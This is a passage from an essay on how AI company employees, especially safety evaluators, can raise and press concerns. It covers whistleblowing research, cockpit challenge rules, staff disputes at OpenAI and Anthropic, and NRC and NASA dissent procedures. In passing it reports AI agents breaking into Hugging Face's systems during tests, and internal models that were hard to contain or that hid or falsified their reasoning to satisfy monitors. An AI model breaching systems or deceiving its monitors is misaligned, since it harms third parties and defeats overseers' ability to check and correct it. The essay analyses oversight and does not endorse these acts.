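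Surveys of other technology workers are easier to find but less relevant. In September 2026 the software company GoTo reported that 31 per cent of employees felt unspoken pressure to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes at work, and 14 per cent said that a leader had told them to keep an error quiet after they reported it (IT Brew, *How to build a strong AI culture*). But GoTo surveyed people who use AI, and the mistakes they had made or found were mostly ordinary.

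In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half had regretted the social effects of something they had worked on at their current company, and 74 per cent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). The second figure is a prediction, like those of the students in Amsterdam. If developers also overestimate their willingness to refuse, the true figure could be higher.

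### What happens to engineers who object

For *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), David Gray Widder and his colleagues asked software engineers for their own stories. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They warn that people with ethical concerns chose to take part, so the study can't measure how common such concerns are. It is useful for its detailed accounts of what people tried and what stopped them.

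One engineer found an apparent error in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several bad crane accidents, so his colleagues welcomed the warning, investigated at once and traced the problem to a data-entry mistake. He later objected to software that rounded map coordinates in a way that would have denied some homeowners flood insurance. He suggested that the program return a "maybe" for houses close to the boundary. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

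He was equally brave both times and proposed an easy fix each time, but in the first case he was helping the company do what it already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues found this pattern throughout their study. Engineers could often get a bug fixed, had more trouble with a feature that somebody had asked for, and had little hope when they objected to the product or the whole business. An evaluator who asks why the model disobeyed an instruction is reporting something close to a bug, while one who says the company should stop building models like this one is objecting to the business.

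Some engineers were freer to object than others. One no longer needed his salary because his father had died and left him insurance money. Another said that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and don't find a new one quickly, so they take whatever work they can get. Several respondents found it harder to complain about a friendly boss, and one thought that working remotely made it easier to object because he cared less what his manager thought of him.

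Objecting hurt people even when they kept their jobs. One man spent weeks in bed with depression after his objection failed. The crane engineer had been so distressed by what an employer asked of him that he vomited in the car park before work.

Famous whistleblowers have fared worse. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020, and spent an hour and a half to three hours researching each. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases. (The figures are ranges because the sources didn't settle every case.) Whistleblowing damaged the person's career in 43 to 57 per cent and improved it in 17 to 30 per cent. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

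Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only famous and successful cases. An employee whose manager reads her memo, thanks her and reruns the test won't appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, and neither will one whom the company quietly dismissed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how risky it is to write a memo. Half of the 30 first reported internally, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside, which may be why they made the lists.

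### Challenging the captain

Airlines have a strong reason to find out why people don't correct their superiors, because passengers can die when a co-pilot keeps quiet. In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents of American airlines between 1978 and 1990 in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The captain was flying the plane in more than four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. Where the board knew the crew's schedule, nearly three-quarters of the accidents happened on the first day the captain and first officer flew together.

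A common mistake was to carry on with a plan, such as a landing approach, after the crew should have abandoned it. This is hard to challenge because a first officer cannot point to anything the captain has just done wrong. The evaluator may face the same difficulty, since the manager is also carrying on with a plan.

The board looked only at accidents. It had no count of how often first officers spoke up or kept quiet on flights that landed safely. So the review shows that unchallenged errors are common in crashes, but it doesn't show how much a challenge lowers the chance of a crash.

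Airlines and the armed forces responded with training that includes the two-challenge rule. A crew member who sees a danger must speak up, and must do so again if he gets no adequate response. If the second challenge also fails, he must go further, which in a cockpit can mean taking the controls. Hospitals borrowed the rule, and anaesthetists have tested it in simulated operations where actors play the surgeon and other staff.

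May Pian-Smith and her colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through one of these simulations in a 2009 study, taught them the rule and ways of phrasing a challenge, and then ran a second simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time. But they had just been taught to challenge people and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Daniel Raemer and his colleagues ran a harder test in 2016, randomly assigning 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first were no better at speaking up during the operation than those who had not yet taken it.

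Trainees may learn such habits more readily than experienced doctors, or the first result might have faded within a month. Either way, a company that runs one workshop and then blames its evaluators for staying silent expects too much of the workshop.

Much of this evidence may not carry over to AI companies. A first officer who corrects the captain is usually applying a rule they both know, such as a minimum altitude. He finds out within minutes whether he was right, and his own life is at risk if he fails to prevent a crash. The evaluator disagrees with her manager about how to interpret four runs out of sixty. She may not find out for months who was right, and any damage will probably fall on somebody else. Her third step is also weaker because she can only escalate, whereas a first officer can take over the plane and an anaesthetist can call another doctor into the room.

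She does have more time than a co-pilot, who may have 20 seconds to overcome his respect for the captain. She has until Monday and can put her challenge in writing, where her manager can't interrupt it. If co-pilots stay silent because they fear confrontation, a memo lets her avoid most of it. But if she fears what colleagues will think of her next month, extra time won't help and may make things worse.

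### Whether organisations do better when people speak

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 American public companies, using records from a firm that runs reporting systems for other companies. Many executives take a large number of reports as a sign that a company is in trouble. If they are right, companies with more reports should face more lawsuits.

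These companies faced fewer lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives the main results of an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. It compares companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

| Companies that used the system more | Over the next year | Over the next three years |
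|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Nor did heavier internal use go with more reports to regulators, as an executive might fear.

The study's explanation is that reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. But the same pattern could arise if good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Consistent with this, companies with weaker corporate governance used the systems less, as did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. Most of the reports concerned matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, where an investigator can often establish what happened. Nobody has shown the same effect for doubts about a technical risk.

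A reporting system may do harm if nothing follows from the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory version of such a system in which managers punished misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as the paper says usually happens in practice. It also says that evidence on how well real systems work is rare, and that a company full of misconduct can use one to look as if it follows the rules. The evaluator's company could do the same with a safety committee that receives memos and never delays anything.

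The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied a different benefit of dissent. When someone sincerely disagrees with a group, the others tend to look for more information and consider more alternatives, and she argues that this happens even if the dissenter is wrong. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) prints the passage from her book that makes this claim.

Many organisations try to get the benefit of dissent without the conflict by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority regardless of personal belief. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate, and found that sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Varol (2018) describes such research as finding little difference in original thinking between groups with an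 appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a person who truly believes something different stimulates others to think, and that people can't argue properly with someone who is playing a part.

These were short laboratory tasks, and a group that thinks of more solutions doesn't necessarily choose the right one. Still, if Nemeth is right, the evaluator's memo may help even when there is no fault to fix, because the executive will look harder at what the monitoring can and can't catch. The findings also give the company a reason not to replace her with a colleague assigned to think of objections. She should avoid sounding like such a colleague, too. If she objects to every release because she thinks that is an evaluator's job, her manager may think she doesn't mean it.

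In an interview quoted in The Waiter's Pad's *Charlan Nemeth* (2018), Nemeth said that a dissenter has to be consistent over time to have any influence, and that people won't think better of her for it. John McCone's experience fits the second point.

There are only a few cases from AI companies. AIWI has reviewed six named whistleblowers in AI and technology, including Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after executives blocked a paper on AI ethics. All six had tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. But six people famous enough to name are a poor guide to everyone else, and the companies may have changed only a little, or for other reasons.

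### A duty that few people carry out

Three-quarters of ordinary students helped a man deceive their friends, but this doesn't show that an evaluator has no duty to press a concern, just as broken promises don't show that promises aren't binding. The students who only heard about the experimenter knew what they ought to do, and 96 per cent said they would do it. The ones in the room would probably have accepted the same standard an hour earlier, but they failed to live up to it.

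The evidence doesn't suggest that speaking up is impossible, which would remove any duty to do it. Fourteen students reported the experimenter, and 16 of Rank and Jacobson's 18 nurses held back from giving the overdose. Defying authority was hard for the students but apparently less so for the nurses.

People usually blame someone less for staying silent when most decent people would have done the same under the same pressure, and outsiders judge that pressure badly. An evaluator on a work visa who drops a safety concern after her manager snaps at her has still failed in her duty. But anyone who feels contempt for her may be overestimating their own courage, as the students in Amsterdam did. An evaluator with savings, a sympathetic director and a reporting channel that works has much less excuse.

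Leadership controls many of the pressures that silence people, so it shares the obligation. Managers decide whether staff can consult each other, whether reports are answered and what happens to the people who make them. One of the companies in Widder and colleagues' study let any employee decline to work on military software, so refusing did not require courage. A summary in The Psychologist of a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli and others suggests that organisations concentrate too much on protecting whistleblowers afterwards. They could also teach staff what counts as enough evidence to speak, and discourage colleagues from dismissing what someone has seen. The evaluator would have found it useful to know in advance whether four runs were enough.

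Executives also have to stop treating silence as good news. Suppose again that 2 in 100 releases have a serious fault, and that an evaluator becomes worried about 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If she always says so when she is worried, her silence should lower the executive's estimate of a fault from 2 per cent to

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

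Now suppose that she speaks up only one time in ten when she is worried, roughly the rate at which the students reported the experimenter. She will stay silent about 91 per cent of the faulty releases and 99 per cent of the sound ones, and the estimate falls only to

0.02 × 0.91 / (0.02 × 0.91 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 1.8%.

When employees are afraid to speak up, the executive learns almost nothing when nobody objects. Asking everyone on a crowded conference call whether they disagree, as Reinartz did before the Challenger launch, does little to fix this. The executive would do better to ask the evaluator, by name and in private, whether she has seen anything she can't explain. He has then made speaking up about as easy for her as he can, and if she has a concern but still answers no, most of the blame for her silence is hers again.

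## What happened when staff at AI companies pressed

Staff at AI companies have argued in meetings, written to board members, resigned, talked to reporters and signed open letters. OpenAI has fired at least five researchers for allegedly mishandling information. Most of what the public knows about these disputes comes from people who lost them and from company statements that give few details.

### Before 2026

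In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, having disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities for some time. He had helped lead the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaints that the team was "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team the week he resigned.

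Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that such departures are themselves a warning, because people who believed AI could be deadly were giving up perhaps the best place to work on the problem. Leike's departure is good evidence that he was sincere. But he soon joined Anthropic, a rival where he could do similar work, so he gave up less than Salib's argument assumes. Outsiders also couldn't tell from his departure whether he had been right about the computing power.

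A month earlier, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, from the same team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had recently left it. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign spies, and that the company gave him a formal warning for it. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

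Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned that April and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Departing employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo thought he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes what followed. He mentioned the agreement on an online forum, and on 17 May Vox published its terms. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not take anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from it. Anthropic stopped using similar terms that summer.

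Kokotajlo's refusal is the clearest case of one employee changing what a company did. OpenAI had used the terms for years but dropped them within weeks of their becoming public. Altman said he had not known that the company could take back shares, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including him, had approved the provision. But Kokotajlo changed a rule about who may criticise OpenAI, and dropping that rule was much easier for the company than delaying a model would have been.

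On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the *Right to Warn* letter. Besides the demand about confidential information that Joshua Achiam criticised, they asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms, support open criticism and create anonymous ways to report concerns. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. It had also dropped its non-disparagement clause before the letter appeared, so the signers can take little credit for any of these measures. They seem to have had more influence on legislators, who wrote protections for AI whistleblowers into several later bills.

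### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

When an employee raises a concern internally, the public seldom learns of it, because a manager who rejects the concern has no reason to announce it. One such refusal may have become public in October 2026, when twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety record. They said that months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

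Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers got this from The New York Times. They complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter from Casar. The exchange is therefore a second-hand allegation, though a specific one.

If it happened as described, these two employees were in nearly the same position as the evaluator with her four runs. They asked the company to look harder, and their superiors refused because of a launch schedule. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events of July, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have stopped it, but it's much easier to build a monitor that catches a break-in when you already know how it happened. Nobody has published what the two employees proposed, and it's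 unclear whether they asked again after the refusal.

### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been trying to preserve monitorability, the ability to check a model's reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, so people or other software can read it. A company might get a more capable model by letting it do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve monitorability, and Wang was a co-author.

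Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the months before the dismissals:

1. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these harder-to-read designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
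2. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised him to talk to him.
3. Meanwhile METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Korbak argued inside the company that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of outsiders' sight. The company allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's technical contact.
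4. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app.
5. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. OpenAI began looking for the source.
6. Later that month, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later the company fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

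Neither side seems to dispute this outline, though Balesni's account is the only public evidence of what OpenAI authorised. The two sides disagree about what the events mean.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their safety work. Korbak says the company gave him only one reason, how he had communicated with METR | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It has never fired anyone for raising concerns |
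| Confidential information | They never shared any with people outside the company | They committed a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond what they have described |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email, which Wang could read | She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident | The access itself was not the problem |

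The researchers also deny being the source for The Information, as does Greenblatt.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve monitorability and to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. They said that OpenAI had been making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

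OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026). They agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to monitorability and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They stood by the dismissals and said they did not think a "back and forth" about individual employees would be productive.

### What outsiders cannot check

To decide between these accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, some of which have disappeared. They would also need OpenAI's rules as they stood in August, whatever permission it gave Balesni, and the findings of its investigation. OpenAI has published none of this. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and Korbak says nobody told him what he had said to METR that was wrong, or when he had said it.

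Even all of that would show only whether the three broke a rule, and a company can find a real violation because it searched harder among people who had annoyed it. To learn whether that happened here, someone would have to compare them with colleagues who also used Signal or talked to outsiders. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees, who may have done nothing wrong or may have been less outspoken. Casar and his colleagues asked the company to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

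Balesni isn't sure about the motive. He said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep" after a hard summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation fits the public facts about as well as retaliation does.

The dismissals may silence people whichever account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but their fear would be reasonable. If OpenAI had announced that the three sent a particular secret to a particular person, other employees would know what to avoid. Since it hasn't, a cautious employee may avoid everything the three were known for, including arguing for METR's access. OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold the details, since companies owe some privacy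 even to people they fire. The researchers could weaken that reason by publicly agreeing to let OpenAI release its findings.

### The evaluators arrive

OpenAI signed the agreements for embedded assessors on 16 November. METR was among the four organisations, although the three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop it.

The agreements still gave the assessors less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors from Apollo Research may speak to. If someone not on the approved list contacts the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes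 Sydney Von Arx, who founded another safety research group. She objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, where staff share their worries. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. The post quotes Apollo's terms for publishing what it learns. Apollo may not publish something it heard from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, though, Apollo can say so in its report.

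These terms protect OpenAI against careless gossip. But they would not help the evaluator much if her manager had refused to pass on the four runs and nobody had put her on the list, because Apollo could not talk to her about the runs without telling the company. Wang made the same point when she said employees may be too frightened to tell the auditors what is really going on.

### Whether an evaluator may hear a secret

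When a company invites in an outside evaluator, it agrees that its staff may tell the evaluator certain things. An employee who shares those things still keeps her promise of confidentiality. Korbak's remark that talking to METR was his job is therefore a complete defence for sharing anything the company agreed to share. The hard cases are those where it is unclear whether the agreement covers the information.

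Suppose the evaluator's company asks an outside assessor to report on whether its models stay within their instructions, but forbids staff to discuss how the models work inside. If the assessor asks her whether she has seen anything odd, she should describe the four runs, because they are what he came to find out. Suppose she then learns that the runs probably come from a secret feature of the model's design. She promised not to reveal it, and the company may have good reasons for keeping it from rivals. But if she says nothing, the assessor may publish a reassuring report that she knows is wrong.

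To keep the secret without misleading the assessor, she can tell him that there is something relevant she isn't free to discuss, and tell her manager that she has said so. The assessor can then ask the company for it, or state in his report that he didn't see it. A rival might learn a little from knowing that a secret exists, but much less than from the secret itself. If the company forbids her to say even this, it is using the assessor to mislead the public, and she has very little obligation left to keep her promise of confidentiality.

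In its own agreement with METR, announced in October, Anthropic tried to settle in advance what employees could share. It told them to share information freely except in some named categories, including model architectures, the internal designs of its models. A rule like that might have saved Korbak a good deal of trouble, but the architecture exception covers what he and his colleagues were most worried about, a design that hides a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry would have to press it inside the company, or tell METR only that the model has become harder to monitor.

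Greenblatt's two roles made it harder to tell what Korbak could share with him. Greenblatt had written a proposal that he wanted OpenAI to adopt, and he was also helping METR with an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. Korbak could properly tell him things for the investigation that he could not tell him for the campaign, and a Signal conversation could easily drift from one to the other.

Disappearing messages protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the evidence an honest employee needs when her employer accuses her of leaking. Someone who talks to an outsider under unclear rules would do better to ask for the rules in writing and use a channel that keeps a record, even though the company can read it. This is easy to say in hindsight, and Korbak was working in a hurry on an unprecedented investigation.

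### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a long public post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

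Coxon's work made models more capable, so Michael Davis's argument from complicity applies to him more directly than to a safety researcher. Like Rotblat, he could stop contributing by leaving. But he also wanted to change the industry's course, and he urged researchers at other companies to call for different conditions.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling AI much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Both said much of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs, their access to the models and their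 seats in meetings. But Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to speak, and reporters may have paid more attention to them because of it.

An employee who resigns without a specific complaint gives leadership nothing to answer. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led research on safeguards, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. The same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Her concern was specific enough to check in a few years. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that OpenAI would later abandon its promises to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, because it was building a business that depended on advertising.

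David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn, after three and a half years. The Indian Express reports that he had helped draft the company's preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he complained that OpenAI releases systems and then strengthens their safeguards when problems appear, and he wanted it to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

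According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson also said that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible.

Speed is a serious reason for failing to change a company's culture, because an employee needs time to persuade people, and a company that is always a few weeks from a launch never has any. It is a much weaker excuse for failing to object to a particular release. The head of safety reporting could have declined to write the next report until the company answered a question, and executives would have noticed quickly. He may have tried something like this, or judged that they would give the job to somebody else. Leaving allowed him to speak freely, but it also meant that OpenAI no longer had an employee who had been willing to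 make it explain its risks.

He admitted in the essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that resigning from OpenAI over safety had become "something of a cliché". Each such resignation probably surprises readers less than the one before. It also leaves fewer worried people inside the company to make the argument Robinson had no time for.

### People who signed together

More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow down together. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signers from OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing" for this idea.

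A single evaluator who asks for a slower pace may lose her manager's goodwill. When 394 people ask together, a manager can't easily hold it against any one of them, and each learns that hundreds of colleagues agree. Where people keep quiet in meetings, learning this may matter more than the protection. It also provides some of the evidence needed for Davis's agreement among professionals, since an evaluator at one company can now see that evaluators elsewhere want the same thing.

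However, the letter was easier to sign than a demand to stop Monday's release, because signers didn't have to say that a particular launch was wrong or that their own company should wait while others went ahead. That helps explain why senior researchers could sign it too. Someone who signed in July could still refuse to give the evaluator two weeks in August without contradicting themselves.

### Models that staff do not want released

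By November the argument had moved to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

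An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they were anonymous, and some worked outside the companies. The report doesn't specify how many employees "many" means, or whether any formally asked leadership to hold back a model and were refused. So it documents an argument inside the companies but doesn't show that leadership overruled anyone. After it appeared, Casar said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Their testimony would help, if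 they could give it without losing their jobs.

Anthropic's reply contains a good argument that its worried employees could use. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and it did its damage during a test. A company that can't contain a model in tests doesn't remove the danger by cancelling the launch if it still uses the model on its own computers. An employee who thinks a model is uncontrollable should therefore ask for limits on how the company itself uses it. Employees who want to stop training have a consistent position, but they are asking for far more than a delay and need correspondingly stronger evidence.

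### Did it work?

Curi reports that researchers and other staff claim some victories. They say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had publicly criticised.

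Brockman's decision is the easiest to connect to staff pressure, since some of his researchers had objected to that group. The connection is more doubtful for the bills, because people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. Once executives expected some regulation anyway, they had reason to support a bill they could influence.

The cause of the pauses in training is even harder to establish. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to employees' concerns, including the July letter. But both companies had just learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, which would have worried executives even without pressure from staff. On 28 August, while its staff were still arguing about the pace, OpenAI began training a model that it expected to be much more powerful than Astra.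 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing in September, soon after Coxon's resignation, but neither stopped building stronger models.

Staff pressure has the best record when the request was specific and easy for the company to grant, such as removing a contract clause or cancelling a donation. No one can yet show that staff objections stopped a company from releasing a model.

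### Why companies listen to some researchers

Few engineers have ever had as much bargaining power as the best AI researchers. In 2025, companies competing to hire them offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

Suppose again that a two-week delay costs a company $20 million, and that the leading researcher who asks for it would cost $150 million to replace. With a one in five chance that she leaves if refused, refusing costs the company $30 million on average, so even an executive who cared nothing about safety should grant the delay. If the evaluator asked instead, and replacing her would cost only $2 million, the same chance of losing her would cost the company $400,000 on average, and that executive should refuse.

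The researchers can also bear the risk, because some are already rich and rivals or nonprofits will hire them. Two signers of the *Right to Warn* letter who had worked at OpenAI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. By contrast, an engineer who fell out with Morton Thiokol in 1986 had few other places to build booster rockets.

But this power belongs mostly to people who make models more capable. The company slows down if they leave, while losing an evaluator makes it easier to release a model. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were well known in their field, but OpenAI still fired them within a week of looking at their phones.

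Companies that give in to their most valuable staff do not necessarily become safer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he was back within days. These staff were also pressing leadership, and they won more completely than any safety researcher has since. An executive who listens to the people whose departure would hurt the company most will sometimes hear a warning, but he has no particular reason to listen to one from a safety evaluator.

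## How an AI developer can hear and answer a concern

A company can set up a dissent channel to hear an evaluator's concerns even when it isn't afraid of losing her. This is a formal procedure that sends a disagreement to someone other than the manager who overruled her and requires an answer. Three parts of the American government have run such channels for years, with mixed results.

### Disagreeing about reactors

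The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Since 1980 its staff have been able to file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken. Employees and contractors may both do so, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The filer writes down the agency's position, her own position, and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
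2. A panel of three people reviews the case. She has a say in choosing one of them.
3. The panel reports to the head of the office or region concerned, who decides and gives her the reasons in writing.
4. If she still disagrees, she may appeal to the agency's most senior staff official.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to decide on a staff concern within a few months, but hard cases take longer, and filing a concern does not by itself stop the disputed activity. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the reactors could survive an earthquake on a newly discovered fault. The panel and the office head disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014, after 14 months in which the reactors kept running.

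Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited much longer for an answer. In the early 1990s he objected to a method for deciding which cracked steam-generator tubes a plant could keep using. An independent advisory committee did not review his case until 2001. It concluded that the method could protect the public, but that some of his concerns had merit and needed research. If the cracks had been as dangerous as he feared, the review would have come years too late.

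The evaluator would find a second NRC procedure, non-concurrence, more useful because it applies before the agency decides. An employee who disagrees with a draft document writes down why, a manager responds, and both papers stay attached to the draft when it goes up for signature, so whoever signs it knows that somebody objected. At Thiokol, Kilminster's signed recommendation reached NASA with no indication that any engineer opposed it.

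Neither procedure removes the fear of speaking up. Some people who used them said in the agency's surveys that they believed using them had hurt their careers.

### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia wanted people outside the shuttle programme to control its technical rules. NASA responded by creating technical authorities, who are engineers, safety officers and doctors with their own chain of command up to the head of the agency. Project managers need their agreement for an exception to one of their requirements, and do not decide whether they get promoted.

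NASA also gave everyone on a project three choices when a manager makes a decision: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and file a formal dissent. To file a dissent, the dissenter and the manager write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their two positions and what each recommends. They present it together to the next level of management and the next level of technical authority. If the dissenter loses, she can keep appealing, up to the Administrator, who runs NASA.

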